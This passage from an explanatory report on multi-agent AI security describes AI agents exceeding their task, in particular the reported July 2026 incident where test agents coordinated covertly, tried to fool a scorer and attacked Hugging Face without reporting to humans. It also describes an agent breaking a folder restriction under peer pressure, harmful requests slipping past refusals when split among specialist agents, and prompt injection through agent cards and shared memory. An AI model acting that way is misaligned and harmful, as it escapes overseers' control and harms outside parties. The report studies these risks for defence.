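1. An injected instruction enters text that an agent reads.
2. The instruction makes the agent call an internal tool through MCP.
3. The agent delegates a task through A2A to a second agent, which inherits the trust placed in the first.
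4. The second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

By the fourth step, the outside service is dealing with an agent it would never have linked to the hostile text. *Protocol Pivoting* describes a route in the opposite direction, in which a malicious agent poses as a legitimate one over A2A to gain access to tools available through MCP.

There is little evidence for the full sequence. Syed tested his detection software on servers he had built with known flaws, and he lists movement between protocols as a subject for further analysis. He submitted his document as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, where it has no formal standing.

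Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*. He is right about how the attack starts, and the insurer's pipeline shows that a relayed instruction can gain authority without any change of protocol. The new name is more useful for describing what happens afterwards. Developpez compares the protocols to guarded front doors with an unwatched corridor between them. The A2A log would record a valid delegation from a known agent, so an investigator would also need the MCP log to find out what prompted it.

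### Identity and reputation among strangers

On an open platform, an agent's identity is usually an account and a secret key. A key that has stayed secret shows that whoever is posting today also controlled the account yesterday, but not who that is, whether they have other accounts or whether they are honest. The security firm Permiso found agents on Moltbook trying to establish false authority over others, according to SecurityWeek's *Security Analysis of Moltbook Agent Network*. Some told other agents to delete their own accounts, and others promoted schemes to push up the price of a cryptocurrency.

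An agent that can't verify a stranger might ask other agents about it, but their answers are unreliable in a Sybil attack, where one person poses as many agents. Suppose an agent asks five others whether a skill is safe to install. If each is independently right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 94 per cent of the time. If one person runs all five on the same model and they always agree, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time. If that person also wrote the skill, all five will probably recommend it. Asking more agents doesn't help if the same person can create those too.

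Reputation systems score an account on a long record of behavior rather than a single opinion, and other agents use the score to decide how far to trust it. This works best when new accounts are hard to get, because otherwise the owner of a badly rated account can abandon it and start again. One person's accounts can also rate each other. Wiz found an average of 88 accounts per owner on Moltbook. An owner with that many could cast 7,656 upvotes by having each account upvote one post from each of the others (88 × 87).

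An honestly earned score can also mislead, because it describes only past behavior. Someone can behave well for months to prepare for one profitable fraud. A malicious skill or a sentence in memory can also change an agent's behavior overnight without its owner's knowledge, and the agent keeps its score.

Agents in an open society still trust some text because of its source, namely the files on their own machines. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* argues that OpenClaw treats every command it processes as if it came from the owner, and has no layer that separates the owner's wishes from outside text. An OpenClaw agent can edit HEARTBEAT.md, the file that lists its routine background tasks. If it copies an instruction from a Moltbook post into that file, the instruction becomes one of its own tasks. The stranger's text then has the owner's authority, much as the note in the plumber's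 invoice gained the insurer's.

### Moltbook's exposed database

For a time, accounts on Moltbook did not provide even the limited proof of identity that a secret key provides. Researchers at Wiz found an exposed key that let anyone who had it read and change the site's entire live database. According to SecurityWeek, the exposed data included 1.5 million agent login tokens, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages between agents. Wiz told the developer, who quickly fixed the flaw.

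Someone with an agent's token could have posted under its name, and someone with permission to change the database could have rewritten posts without logging in as anyone. A post from that period is therefore weaker evidence of what the named agent wrote than it appears. This matters for the several studies that draw on posts from the site's first days. Nothing in SecurityWeek's account indicates that anyone altered posts on a large scale, but a researcher who quotes one striking post from those days can't rule out that a person inserted it.

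The flaw also meant that anyone who controlled the database could change what every agent read. Irregular warns that a weakness in the shared platform could let an attacker take over accounts and redirect many agents at once.

Wiz's other finding, that about 17,000 people had registered the 1.5 million agents, affects any claim about what "the agents" believe or do. If one owner gives 88 agents the same instructions and they all praise the same religion, an observer has learned about one owner's choice, 88 times over. Statisticians have a standard correction for samples that consist of groups of similar members. If n agents belong to groups of equal size m, and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group, they carry about as much information as

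n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent agents. The table applies this to Moltbook's early figures, with n = 1.5 million and m = 88. Nobody has measured ρ, so its values are only illustrations.

| How alike one owner's agents are (ρ) | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---|
| 0 (no more alike than strangers' agents) | 1,500,000 |
| 0.1 | about 155,000 |
| 0.5 | about 34,000 |
| 1 (identical) | about 17,000 |

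Even modest similarity between agents with the same owner removes most of the apparent sample. The effective sample size is probably smaller than the formula gives for any ρ above zero, because some owners had far more than 88 agents and others had one. Agents with different owners aren't fully independent either, because many run on the same few models and read the same instruction files from the site.

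The ratio describes registered accounts, many of which may never have posted, so it may not hold for the agents that appear in a study of posts. Researchers would need to know who owns the agents they counted before claiming that thousands of agents independently reached the same view. Without ownership data, they can still describe what an agent visiting the site would read, because that agent receives the duplicates too.

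### What MCP and A2A authenticate

Suppose a policyholder's agent contacts the insurer and asks it to pay a claim into a new account. The insurer needs to know which agent this is, whom it acts for, and whether that person authorised this request. MCP and A2A help the insurer identify the agent and, in part, whom it acts for, but they do much less to establish whether that person authorised the request.

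The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* dates the latest version of MCP to 28 July 2026. MCP servers that require authorisation use OAuth 2.1, a version of the system behind "sign in with" buttons on websites. The user signs in and approves certain kinds of access. The program that runs the agent then receives a token, which it presents when it calls the server. The token shows that someone granted this access, but not whether the agent is making a particular call because its user asked for something or because it read a hostile web page.

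*MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) lists stricter authorisation and the removal of sessions among the main changes in the release candidate for that version. The security blog SnailSploit describes MCP's rules for obtaining access as more prescriptive than A2A's, so Syed's claim in June that MCP had no binding security requirements seems too sweeping. But SnailSploit also notes that authentication is optional under both protocols, so an operator can comply with either without authenticating anyone.

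A server can also accept a token meant for another service. The security firm Bishop Fox describes "token passthrough", in which an MCP server takes a token from an agent without checking which service it is for, and forwards it to another service. If the insurer's document server forwards a policyholder's token to the payment system, the payment system receives a valid token but may have no record that the request came through the document server. The audit trail and any controls that depend on identifying the calling program then fail.

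Under A2A, an agent publishes an agent card, a short file that describes what it can do and how other agents should log in to it. According to SnailSploit, agents prove their identity through the web connection rather than in the messages themselves, and signing the card is optional. Other agents have no cryptographic way to confirm who wrote an unsigned card.

A valid signature would confirm who wrote the card, but it would not make the card's text safe to read. *One Agent to Rule Them All*, a talk on A2A, explains that a delegating agent may include other agents' cards in its own instructions to choose among them. A malicious agent can therefore attack the delegating agent before doing any work for it, by putting an injection in its card's description.

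Researchers at Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied what a malicious agent can do once another agent has agreed to work with it. In the attack they call "agent session smuggling", the malicious agent manipulates its partner over the course of a conversation, adapting to the replies and building trust, which a hostile document can't do. They stress that this is not a flaw in A2A. One agent can still manipulate another when the protocol has connected two correctly identified agents.

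The table sums up how the protocols deal with the insurer's questions.

| The insurer's question | MCP | A2A | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | A token can identify the program that is calling, if the server requires one | The web connection can identify the caller, and the agent's card may have a signature | Whether someone has hijacked the agent, and which subagent made the request |
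| Whom does it act for? | The token can represent a user who approved access | Depends on how the two parties set up the login | Which person is behind a request after several handoffs |
| Did that person authorise this request? | The token limits the kinds of access | The receiving agent's operator sets the rules | Whether the person wanted this particular action |

David Soria Parra of Anthropic, who co-created MCP, told a conference in September that systems must make clear which user an agent is acting for and authorise its actions according to permissions and policy. ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから* reports that he named authentication and authorisation among the priorities for the next twelve months.

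Better identification of the agent and its user would have stopped an impostor from contacting the insurer, but it would not help if the policyholder's real agent had picked up a prompt injection on another website. The agent would have a genuine token and would truthfully name the policyholder as its principal, and she might well have given it permission to manage her claim. To find out whether she wanted the money sent to a new account, the insurer would have to ask her through a channel the agent does not control.

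## How roles, links and shared memory change what a task system refuses

Checking a request with the user doesn't protect a system when the user is the attacker. Someone may sign in under their own name and ask a company's agents to send a phishing email or write malware. The operator then relies partly on the models, which AI companies train to refuse such requests. But most of the evidence in 22 attack studies with public materials came from single agents, according to *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026). Unlike a single agent, which sees the whole request, an agent in a task system may see only the part it has to carry out.

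### How a harmful request gets past the specialists

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to a single agent and to twelve arrangements of several agents. The requests came from existing tests for single agents: 100 browser tasks such as fraud and phishing, 160 requests for malicious code, and 44 desktop tasks such as forging identity documents. The attacker was always the user, so the results don't measure prompt injection.

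One browser task was to email a manager while posing as a vendor, mention an invented meeting and ask for sensitive project details. A single agent running on GPT-4o refused. The researchers then gave the task to a coordinator with four specialists, one each for clicking, filling in text, scrolling and navigating. The coordinator told the text specialist to enter the address, a subject line and a polite message asking for the project details, and told the click specialist to press "Send". Each step looked like ordinary office work, and no agent refused.

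The software starts each specialist with an empty context and gives it only the coordinator's latest instruction, so the specialist doesn't see the user's request unless the coordinator copies it in. A similar arrangement in the coding team described earlier limited how much hostile text a compromised coordinator would pass on by accident, but here it hides the user's purpose from the specialists.

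The coordinator sees the whole request, so splitting the task among specialists can't explain why it goes ahead. GPT-4o refused 75 per cent of the browser requests at the planning stage when it worked alone, but only 45 per cent when it coordinated four specialists. Hagag and colleagues write that coordinators divide up tasks without evaluating whether they are safe. The wording of the prompts may contribute, since the coordinator's instructions are to analyse the page and decide which specialist to dispatch next, and no agent's prompt mentions safety. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of that wording from the effect of having specialists.

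### What GPT-4o completed

Language-model judges sorted every run into one of four outcomes. In a planning refusal, the system turns the request down before starting. In an execution refusal, an agent refuses after the coordinator has delegated the work. The other two outcomes are partial harm, where agents take at least one harmful step but don't finish, and completed harm. For the code tasks, the judge read the program without running it, so completed harm there means only that the malware looked correct.

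The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that ended in completed harm.

| Arrangement (GPT-4o) | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Coordinator and one executor, which gets a general goal | 5.0 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Coordinator and one executor, which gets a detailed plan | 5.0 | 23.1 | 4.5 |
| Coordinator and one executor, one step at a time | 3.0 | 25.0 | 2.3 |
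| Coordinator and two specialists | 38.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Coordinator and three specialists | 27.0 | 23.8 | 6.8 |
| Coordinator and four specialists (star) | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Four specialists in a chain | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Four specialists in a mesh | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

On browser tasks, completed harm rose from 10 per cent to 38 per cent with two specialists, far too large a change to be chance. The fall to 3 per cent with stepwise execution is less certain, because the 95 per cent intervals overlap. By a standard method, they are about 5.5 to 17.4 per cent for 10 in 100 and 1.0 to 8.5 per cent for 3 in 100. The stepwise system also did partial harm in another 11 per cent of runs. Its executor handled one action at a time, much as the specialists did, so small steps alone don't explain the rise to 38 per cent.

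On code tasks, every arrangement with several agents did worse than the single agent. With two specialists, half of runs ended in partial or completed harm, compared with 13 per cent for one agent. The specialists refused some of what the coordinator let through. Execution refusals rose from 2.5 to 35.6 per cent, perhaps because an instruction to write part of a program reveals more than an instruction to click a button. In one example, the coordinator worded its request as neutral engineering work, but the function's name still described a flooding attack.

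The desktop percentages are less precise than they look because they are based on only 44 tasks. The rate rose from 4.5 per cent for one agent to 15.9 per cent for the chain, which is an increase from two tasks to seven.

### Whether the riskier systems also worked better

The single agent completed 92.9 per cent of the harmless browser tasks, and the systems in which a coordinator directed two to four specialists completed 95 to 98 per cent. An operator who tested only harmless tasks would therefore see no reason to avoid specialists, and might prefer them.

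This doesn't hold for code. The single agent completed 58 per cent of the harmless programming tasks, while coordinators with two to four specialists completed only 38 to 48 per cent. The chain completed 56 per cent and the mesh 54 per cent. Stepwise execution did best, at 70 per cent, but it also completed harmful tasks at more than double the single agent's rate.

GPT-4o's desktop results are almost no help in judging this trade-off, because it completed only one of 50 harmless tasks as a single agent and none in any other arrangement. (It could complete a few of the harmful tasks because they were often simpler.) GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, completed 42 per cent of the harmless desktop tasks and 11.4 per cent of the harmful ones as a single agent. With four specialists, it completed 22 and 6.8 per cent. Dividing the work made that system much less useful and, if anything, slightly safer.

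### Newer and better-trained models

GPT-4o is an old model by 2026 standards. Hagag and colleagues also tested five others. All six models did the browser tasks, three did the desktop tasks and two did the code tasks. On the browser, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 per cent of the harmful tasks however the roles were divided, and Claude Sonnet 4 at most 7 per cent. Two open-weight models did much worse. Qwen3-VL's rate rose from 9 per cent alone to 40 per cent with two specialists, and Llama 70B's rose from 27 to 42 per cent. On code, GPT-5.4 completed no harmful requests in the star arrangements and 2 of 160 in the chain.

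*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, repeated the browser test with other models. Completed harm for Qwen3-235B rose from 17 per cent as a single agent to 36 per cent in a star arrangement, a difference of 19 points (95 per cent interval 7 to 31). GPT-5.4 stayed at 3 per cent. The choice of model made a larger difference than the arrangement, with completed harm among single agents ranging from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 27 per cent for Llama 70B.

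I read this as evidence that the arrangement of agents matters most when the model's own refusals are weak. This still matters in 2026 because many operators use open-weight models to save money or keep data in-house. The low rates for the stronger models were also measured with fixed requests, and an attacker who kept rewording a request might succeed more often. However, an operator would probably tell its agents not to help with crime, and in *ORBIT* a safety instruction alone cut Qwen's rate from 36 per cent to 7 per cent.

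### Star, chain and mesh

With GPT-4o, the star was the riskiest topology for browser tasks and the chain was the riskiest for code tasks. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the chain failed on code because its order (design, write, review, test) resembles normal engineering, so a request for malware reaches the later agents as an apparently approved specification. At the planning stage, the chain refused only 8.1 per cent of the code requests, while the single agent refused 84.4 per cent.

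According to the paper, the mesh did well on the browser because each agent knows the user's goal and can refuse on its own. The mesh also completed the smallest share of harmless browser tasks, 81 per cent.

These explanations are plausible, but the systems compared differ in more than their links. Only the star has a coordinator, and its specialists have less information about the goal than the agents in the mesh. A star whose coordinator forwarded the user's request to every specialist might refuse as often as the mesh. The ranking also varies by model. For Llama 70B on the browser, the mesh and the star were about equally risky, at 36 and 35 per cent, and the chain was safer, at 26 per cent.

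### What agents can see of each other's work

If specialists comply because they know too little, showing them more should help. Hagag and colleagues tested this by varying what agents could see during a task, which is separate from persistent memory. In the private setting, each agent saw only its own work. In another setting, it also saw its own past reasoning. With full shared memory, it saw every agent's actions, observations and reasoning.

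On browser tasks, sharing memory barely changed the rate of completed harm in the star, which went from 31 to 33 per cent. This is some evidence against hidden context being the main problem, although the shared history may not have included the user's original words. On code tasks, sharing raised completed harm in the star from 17.5 to 23.8 per cent and lowered it in the mesh from 20.6 to 15 per cent. The researchers see their clearest harmful effect in the mesh on desktop tasks, where the rate rose at each step, from 13.6 to 18.2 per cent overall. I wouldn't base a design on that result, because the rise was only from six tasks to eight.

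Sharing memory did help with harmless work in the browser mesh, where completion rose from 81 to 97.6 per cent, so an operator may well want it. But it also lets more agents read planted text, as Lee and Tiwari showed with a self-replicating injection in a system where every agent could read the full history. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) treats shared memory as a high-risk surface because an attacker can poison it and use it later to steal data. Shared memory could therefore help an agent recognise a malicious user and also expose it to a malicious document.

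### When one member is faulty or hostile

Other researchers have assumed an honest user and a bad agent inside the system. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues made one agent produce subtle errors in six existing systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance fell by 23.7 per cent in systems where work moved in a line, by 10.5 per cent where agents talked as equals, and by 5.5 per cent in hierarchies.

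They credit the hierarchy's top agent, which compared several answers to the same question. This supports redundancy at least as much as hierarchy. The faulty agent was the only programmer in the linear systems, but in one of the hierarchies it was one of two debaters in front of a judge. A chain with two independent programmers might have coped better. *ResMAS* (2026) partly avoids this difference in roles by keeping the agents' prompts the same, and a hierarchical pattern still withstood disturbance better than a centralised one. It also found that resilience generally grew with the number of agents and links.

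*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) shows why redundancy matters. The researchers left every agent honest and altered the messages on one link at a time. In their customer service system, one agent knows the customer's records, another knows the policy, and a supervisor decides. Changing what the records agent reported could turn a correct refusal of a refund into an approval, because no other agent had the records. On average, altering one link made about 35 per cent of otherwise correct decisions wrong in a chain and 10 per cent in a mesh. When the agents debated a question that all of them could read, the average was about 7 per cent. The models were small open-weight ones, so the ranking of these setups is more useful than the exact rates.

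The mesh's advantage over the chain assumes that only one link is altered in each. An operator who adds links for redundancy also has more links to protect. Counting each direction separately, a mesh of five agents has 20 links, while a chain of five has 4. If an attacker has the same small chance q of altering any link during a task, and an altered link spoils the decision with probability 0.35 in the chain and 0.10 in the mesh, the expected number of spoiled decisions is roughly 4 × 0.35q = 1.4q for the chain and 20 × 0.10q = 2q for the mesh. (This calculation is mine, not the paper's.)

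The attacker's position matters too. In *NetSafe* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues found stars more susceptible to adversarial attack than other patterns. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tested groups of seven with up to six malicious agents. Its best result on a safety test, 94 per cent, came from stars whose malicious agents were all at the edge, so a star can apparently do very well while its centre is honest. On school mathematics the groups held up in most topologies, presumably because an honest agent can check a sum itself.

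### Why the safest topology depends on the attack

A malicious user succeeds when no agent both recognises the purpose of the request and refuses it. Refusal is more likely when more agents know the goal, and less likely when the division of work makes the request look routine. A false message succeeds when the receiver has nothing to compare it with, so chains of agents are more vulnerable and extra sources of information help protect them.

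Extra routes help the attacker when an attack needs text to reach a particular agent. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies a two-part attack that works only if the piece of the task containing a key reaches an agent the attacker has already compromised. Star layouts were often highly exposed, while chains suppressed the attack because the key could get lost at each handoff. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025), hostile content likewise enters through an agent that reads outside material and travels towards one with the authority to act. In its chain, the text must get from the first of seven agents to the last.

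| Attack | Study | Most exposed | Least exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User requests harm in a browser | Hagag and colleagues, GPT-4o | Star | Mesh |
| User requests malicious code | Hagag and colleagues, GPT-4o | Chain | Star |
| One member makes subtle errors | Huang and colleagues | Line | Hierarchy |
| Someone alters one link in customer service | Li and colleagues | Chain | Mesh |
| Two parts of an attack must meet | *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* | Star, in many settings | Chain and similar one-way patterns |

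The studies used different models, tasks and definitions of success, so topologies can be compared only within each row of the table. An operator choosing a topology would have to decide which attack worries them most, then test the actual system. For the insurer's pipeline, I would worry more about a false invoice than about a customer who asks for malware. I would give the assessor its own access to the repair records before changing any links between agents.

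### Without a designer

All of these experiments used small systems that researchers had designed. But in some task systems, software now generates the team and its links for each job. Wibowo and Polyzos warn of "topology injection", in which an attacker manipulates that software into connecting, for example, a public chatbot to a sensitive database. The operator could still forbid such a link in advance.

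In an open society, nobody can choose whether the network is a mesh or a star. Links form as agents reply to one another, and a few busy accounts may become hubs without anyone intending it. *Colosseum* (2026) simulated networks, including random ones, in which hostile agents repeatedly broadcast the same false claim to agents that were scheduling meetings, for example that a colleague was away all week. In most topologies, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of hostile agents. If that holds in larger networks, an attacker with many fake accounts may not need to care much about who is linked to whom.

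The splitting of harmful tasks probably carries over more directly to open societies, because a person can do the coordinator's job. Someone who wants the phishing email could ask one stranger's agent to find the manager's address and another to write a friendly note about a meeting. *ORBIT* cites a 2024 paper on this kind of splitting by Jones and colleagues, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. The operator of a task system can at least collect every instruction and read them together, but when the pieces go to agents with different owners, each owner has a record of only one harmless request.

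An agent also keeps its model's safety training wherever it is used, but each owner picks the model. A company can build its whole team of agents on a model that refuses reliably. On an open platform, if one agent refuses a person's request, that person can take it to another, which may run on a model that refuses less.

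## Group behaviour that no attacker caused

Groups of agents can do harm that no attacker planned and no owner requested. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, each supposed to be working alone on a test question, found one another and broke into another company's systems. People often call such behaviour emergent. For security, the word is more useful if it means group behaviour that no one would have predicted from testing the members one by one, though people often use it for almost any surprise.

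### A testable meaning of emergence

Suppose each of the insurer's three agents does its own step correctly 95 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, the pipeline should get about 86 per cent of claims right (0.95³). A result near 86 per cent is disappointing but not emergent, because it can be predicted by testing each agent separately. If the pipeline got only 60 per cent right, something in the way the agents interact would need explaining.

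Copied errors can look like emergence. When one agent misreads a policy and a hundred others repeat the mistake, the group spreads it, but testing the first agent would have revealed it. Human direction can also look like emergence, since many of Moltbook's agents share an owner and may share that owner's instructions.

The definition also depends on how the agents are tested. An agent that obeys a rule when it works alone may break it after reading its colleagues' messages, so a tester who includes such messages will be surprised less often. Security Boulevard's *Researchers left AI agents alone in a virtual town* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Emergence AI, the company behind the eight simulated towns. Agents running on Claude were peaceful in isolation but took up intimidation and theft when they lived among agents running on other models. The researchers had told the agents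 not to steal or use violence but had given them tools for both. They might have predicted the change by testing one Claude agent among scripted thieves.

### Cascading errors and false consensus

In a pipeline, an early mistake can affect all the later work. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures found in records of task systems at work into fourteen types, in three groups: poor design of the system and its instructions, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result. In one case of misalignment, an agent had the information that a service expected a phone number as the username but didn't pass it to its supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask for it, and the login kept failing.

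Operators often add a critic to catch such mistakes. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, studied a pipeline in which a planner decides what to do, an executor does it and a critic reviews the result. The paper measures how often an agent repairs a wrong answer and how often it spoils a right one. If the executor is right with probability a, and the critic repairs a share r of wrong answers and spoils a share h of right ones, the final accuracy is

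a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r.

The critic improves accuracy only if (1 − a)r is greater than ah, where a is the executor's accuracy, r is the share of wrong answers the critic repairs, and h is the share of right answers it spoils. Suppose, for illustration, that a critic repairs 30 per cent of wrong answers and spoils 5 per cent of right ones. It raises a weak executor's accuracy from 60 to 69 per cent but lowers a strong one's from 90 to 88.5 per cent, because the strong executor produces fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil. An operator who tested the critic only on wrong answers would not expect this loss.

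Barrak found that some models performed consistently as planners, while critics' performance varied widely. Structured handoffs, with saved records of what each agent did, made the pipeline markedly more accurate than a simple one.

A critic can also create a false consensus, in which agents seem to have reached the same view independently but have relied on one another. Suppose a planner wrongly assumes that a web shop's prices include tax. The executor writes code to follow the plan, and the critic confirms that it does. All three agents have approved the prices, but only the planner made a judgement about tax.

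### Peer influence in Check Point's experiment

Agents can also change their behaviour because of what other agents do. The security firm Check Point tested this in 2026, as its engineer Laurmaa describes in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*. An agent on a finance team had to write a report, but the file it needed was in a folder it had been instructed not to open. To obey, it had to say that it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it read a shared board with updates from ten teammates. Check Point had written all the teammates' messages in advance, so only one agent was making decisions.

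| Series | What the teammates did | Runs in which the agent opened the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and single reversal | Neither (baseline) | 33% |
| Arguments and single reversal | Insisted that the restriction had been lifted | 11% |
| Arguments and single reversal | Argued that opening the folder would cost less than staying blocked | 9% |
| Arguments and single reversal | Asked the agent to return a favour | 17% |
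| Arguments and single reversal | One agreed to obey, then opened the folder | 48% |
| Main experiment | No reversals (baseline) | 44% |
| Main experiment | Four reversed | 74% |
| Main experiment | Eight reversed | 98% |

Direct arguments made the agent more likely to obey the rule. Watching teammates change their minds made it less likely to, although they gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to follow them. Laurmaa suggests that the agent treats a reversal as new information but recognises an argument as pressure. If so, the agent's inference may have been reasonable, since a rule may well have changed when eight colleagues who had promised to stay out of a folder all go in.

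Laurmaa attributes the different baselines to the randomness of agents' behaviour. But if each baseline came from 200 runs, chance alone would produce a gap of 11 points or more only about 2 per cent of the time. The scenario may have changed between the two series, so comparisons across them are unreliable. Check Point had also adjusted the scenario until the agent broke the rule about half the time, so the baselines don't show how often agents ignore such rules at work.

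More than 400 violations followed at least one reversal, and the agent didn't mention a teammate in any of them. It gave no explanation in about 90 per cent of these violations, and in the rest it cited an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted. An investigator who read only the agent's log would miss a teammate's influence.

The teammates followed a script, so the experiment measured how one agent responds to a group, not how a whole group behaves. A rough calculation, which is not Laurmaa's, estimates group behaviour from that response. Suppose that eleven agents all respond like the tested one, decide afresh each round, and see how many others broke the rule in the previous round. Linear interpolation between the measured points then gives about 44 per cent breaking the rule in the first round, 76 per cent in the second, 96 per cent in the third and nearly all after that.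 Testing the agent without reversals would have predicted 44 per cent throughout. If the agents almost never broke the rule unprompted, the cascade might not start.

Check Point tested one agent on one unnamed model, and Laurmaa's article ends by promoting the company's security product. The use of scripted messages is less of a concern, because in a follow-up, messages from agents that had actually broken the rule were just as influential. The result still needs to be replicated by researchers with no commercial interest in it.

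### The Hugging Face incident

Laurmaa started from the July 2026 incident, in which no outsider had hijacked or misled the agents. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into practice software through one specified weakness. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test.

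These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day.

The main message board began when one agent, having concluded that its task was impossible, asked whether anyone had an idea. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. The agent may well have been right about its task, since ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the practice programs can't be broken in the intended way. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved.

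By then the agents could already produce the answers. They didn't simply submit them, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check how they had found each answer. They spent days trying to fool this check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding clues about it, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include one.

Agents were able to correct some other mistakes through the board. When their virtual computers began restarting without warning, agents first blamed a shortage of memory, then dropped the idea as others reported restarts with plenty of memory free. They had no such evidence about the scorer, because an agent normally stopped running once it had submitted its answer.

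The agents also developed rules for working together. They used words such as HOLD, VETO and "owner" to manage shared files. One agent wanted to replace a missing file that belonged to another. It looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and went ahead when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan and received none.

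METR traced how agents began using personal mailboxes on the board. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent set one up, apparently independently, because the main list of messages had grown too long. It told others how to leave messages in its mailbox, and other agents copied the practice. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 did so, although one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

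One agent became an important coordinator and sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Some agents sacrificed their own chances of passing so they could run experiments for the group, occasionally after recruiters pressured them. METR noticed no agents that tried to benefit from others' work without doing their share.

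When the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One explained, "task impossible, peers doing it". According to OpenAI, another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. A few refused to take part. Between three and six considered reporting the behaviour to a human or another outsider, but none did.

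METR used a language model to tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 cited helping peers. The count of 21 may understate peer influence, since Check Point's agent never mentioned its teammates. But the agents in the two cases were different, and METR's researchers did not have time to inspect the tags in detail.

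The customs and the division of labour fit the strict meaning of emergence better than the cheating does, because OpenAI's single agents already cheated on tests and a tester might have predicted that the group would too. METR also thinks that the group reached several results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. For example, agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had submitted their answers and stopped running. METR concedes that, without further experiments, it is hard to know how difficult the other results were.

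METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, most of which were extremely long, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. METR warns that its analysis agents may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the group was, or misled the researchers without their noticing.

This case matters to the comparison between task systems and societies because OpenAI had not assembled these agents into a group of any kind. An inventory would have listed thousands of separate agents, each with its own task. They became a multi-agent system when they began to affect one another through something they shared, and within days they had customs, leaders and a common project. In a report published sixteen days before METR's, Reid and colleagues had listed collective capabilities "that no individual agent possesses and no principal sanctioned" among possible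 failures of agent populations.

Every member of the group belonged to OpenAI, which could stop them all, so the group was not fully an open society. But OpenAI did not have a clear picture of what they were doing. An internal team had seen an agent using an earlier message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI began stopping the remaining test runs on 19 July, eleven days after the main board appeared.

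### Norm enforcement on Moltbook

Groups may also restrain their members. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang used keywords to sort 5,712 comments by agents into endorsements, warnings, hostile remarks and everything else. Posts containing instructions drew a larger share of warnings than other posts and slightly fewer endorsements, and hostile remarks were rare. Manik and Wang interpret this as a sign of "selective social regulation" without human oversight.

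The method can't distinguish enforcement from agreement because it counts a comment as a warning if it contains words such as "unsafe" or "risky". An agent that agreed with a post about unsafe skills could therefore appear to be enforcing a norm against it. The dataset has only about one comment for every seven posts, so many instructions must have gone unchallenged. Manik and Wang had no data on whether any agent carried out an instruction or abandoned one after a warning.

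It is also unclear whether the warnings came from the group. AI companies train models to caution people about risky commands, so an agent that saw one of these posts on its own might reply similarly. Researchers could test this by showing the posts to the same models one at a time, outside Moltbook. If the models gave warnings at the same rate, the warnings on Moltbook would not be evidence of a group norm.

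### The same society ten times

Most studies of simulated societies describe a single run, so it is hard to tell a regular pattern from an accident. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, ran the same closed simulation ten times. It had fifty agents, all built on one Qwen model, and each agent had a fixed biography and a memory that it wrote itself. The agents had no task, and could post publicly, send private messages or talk in groups.

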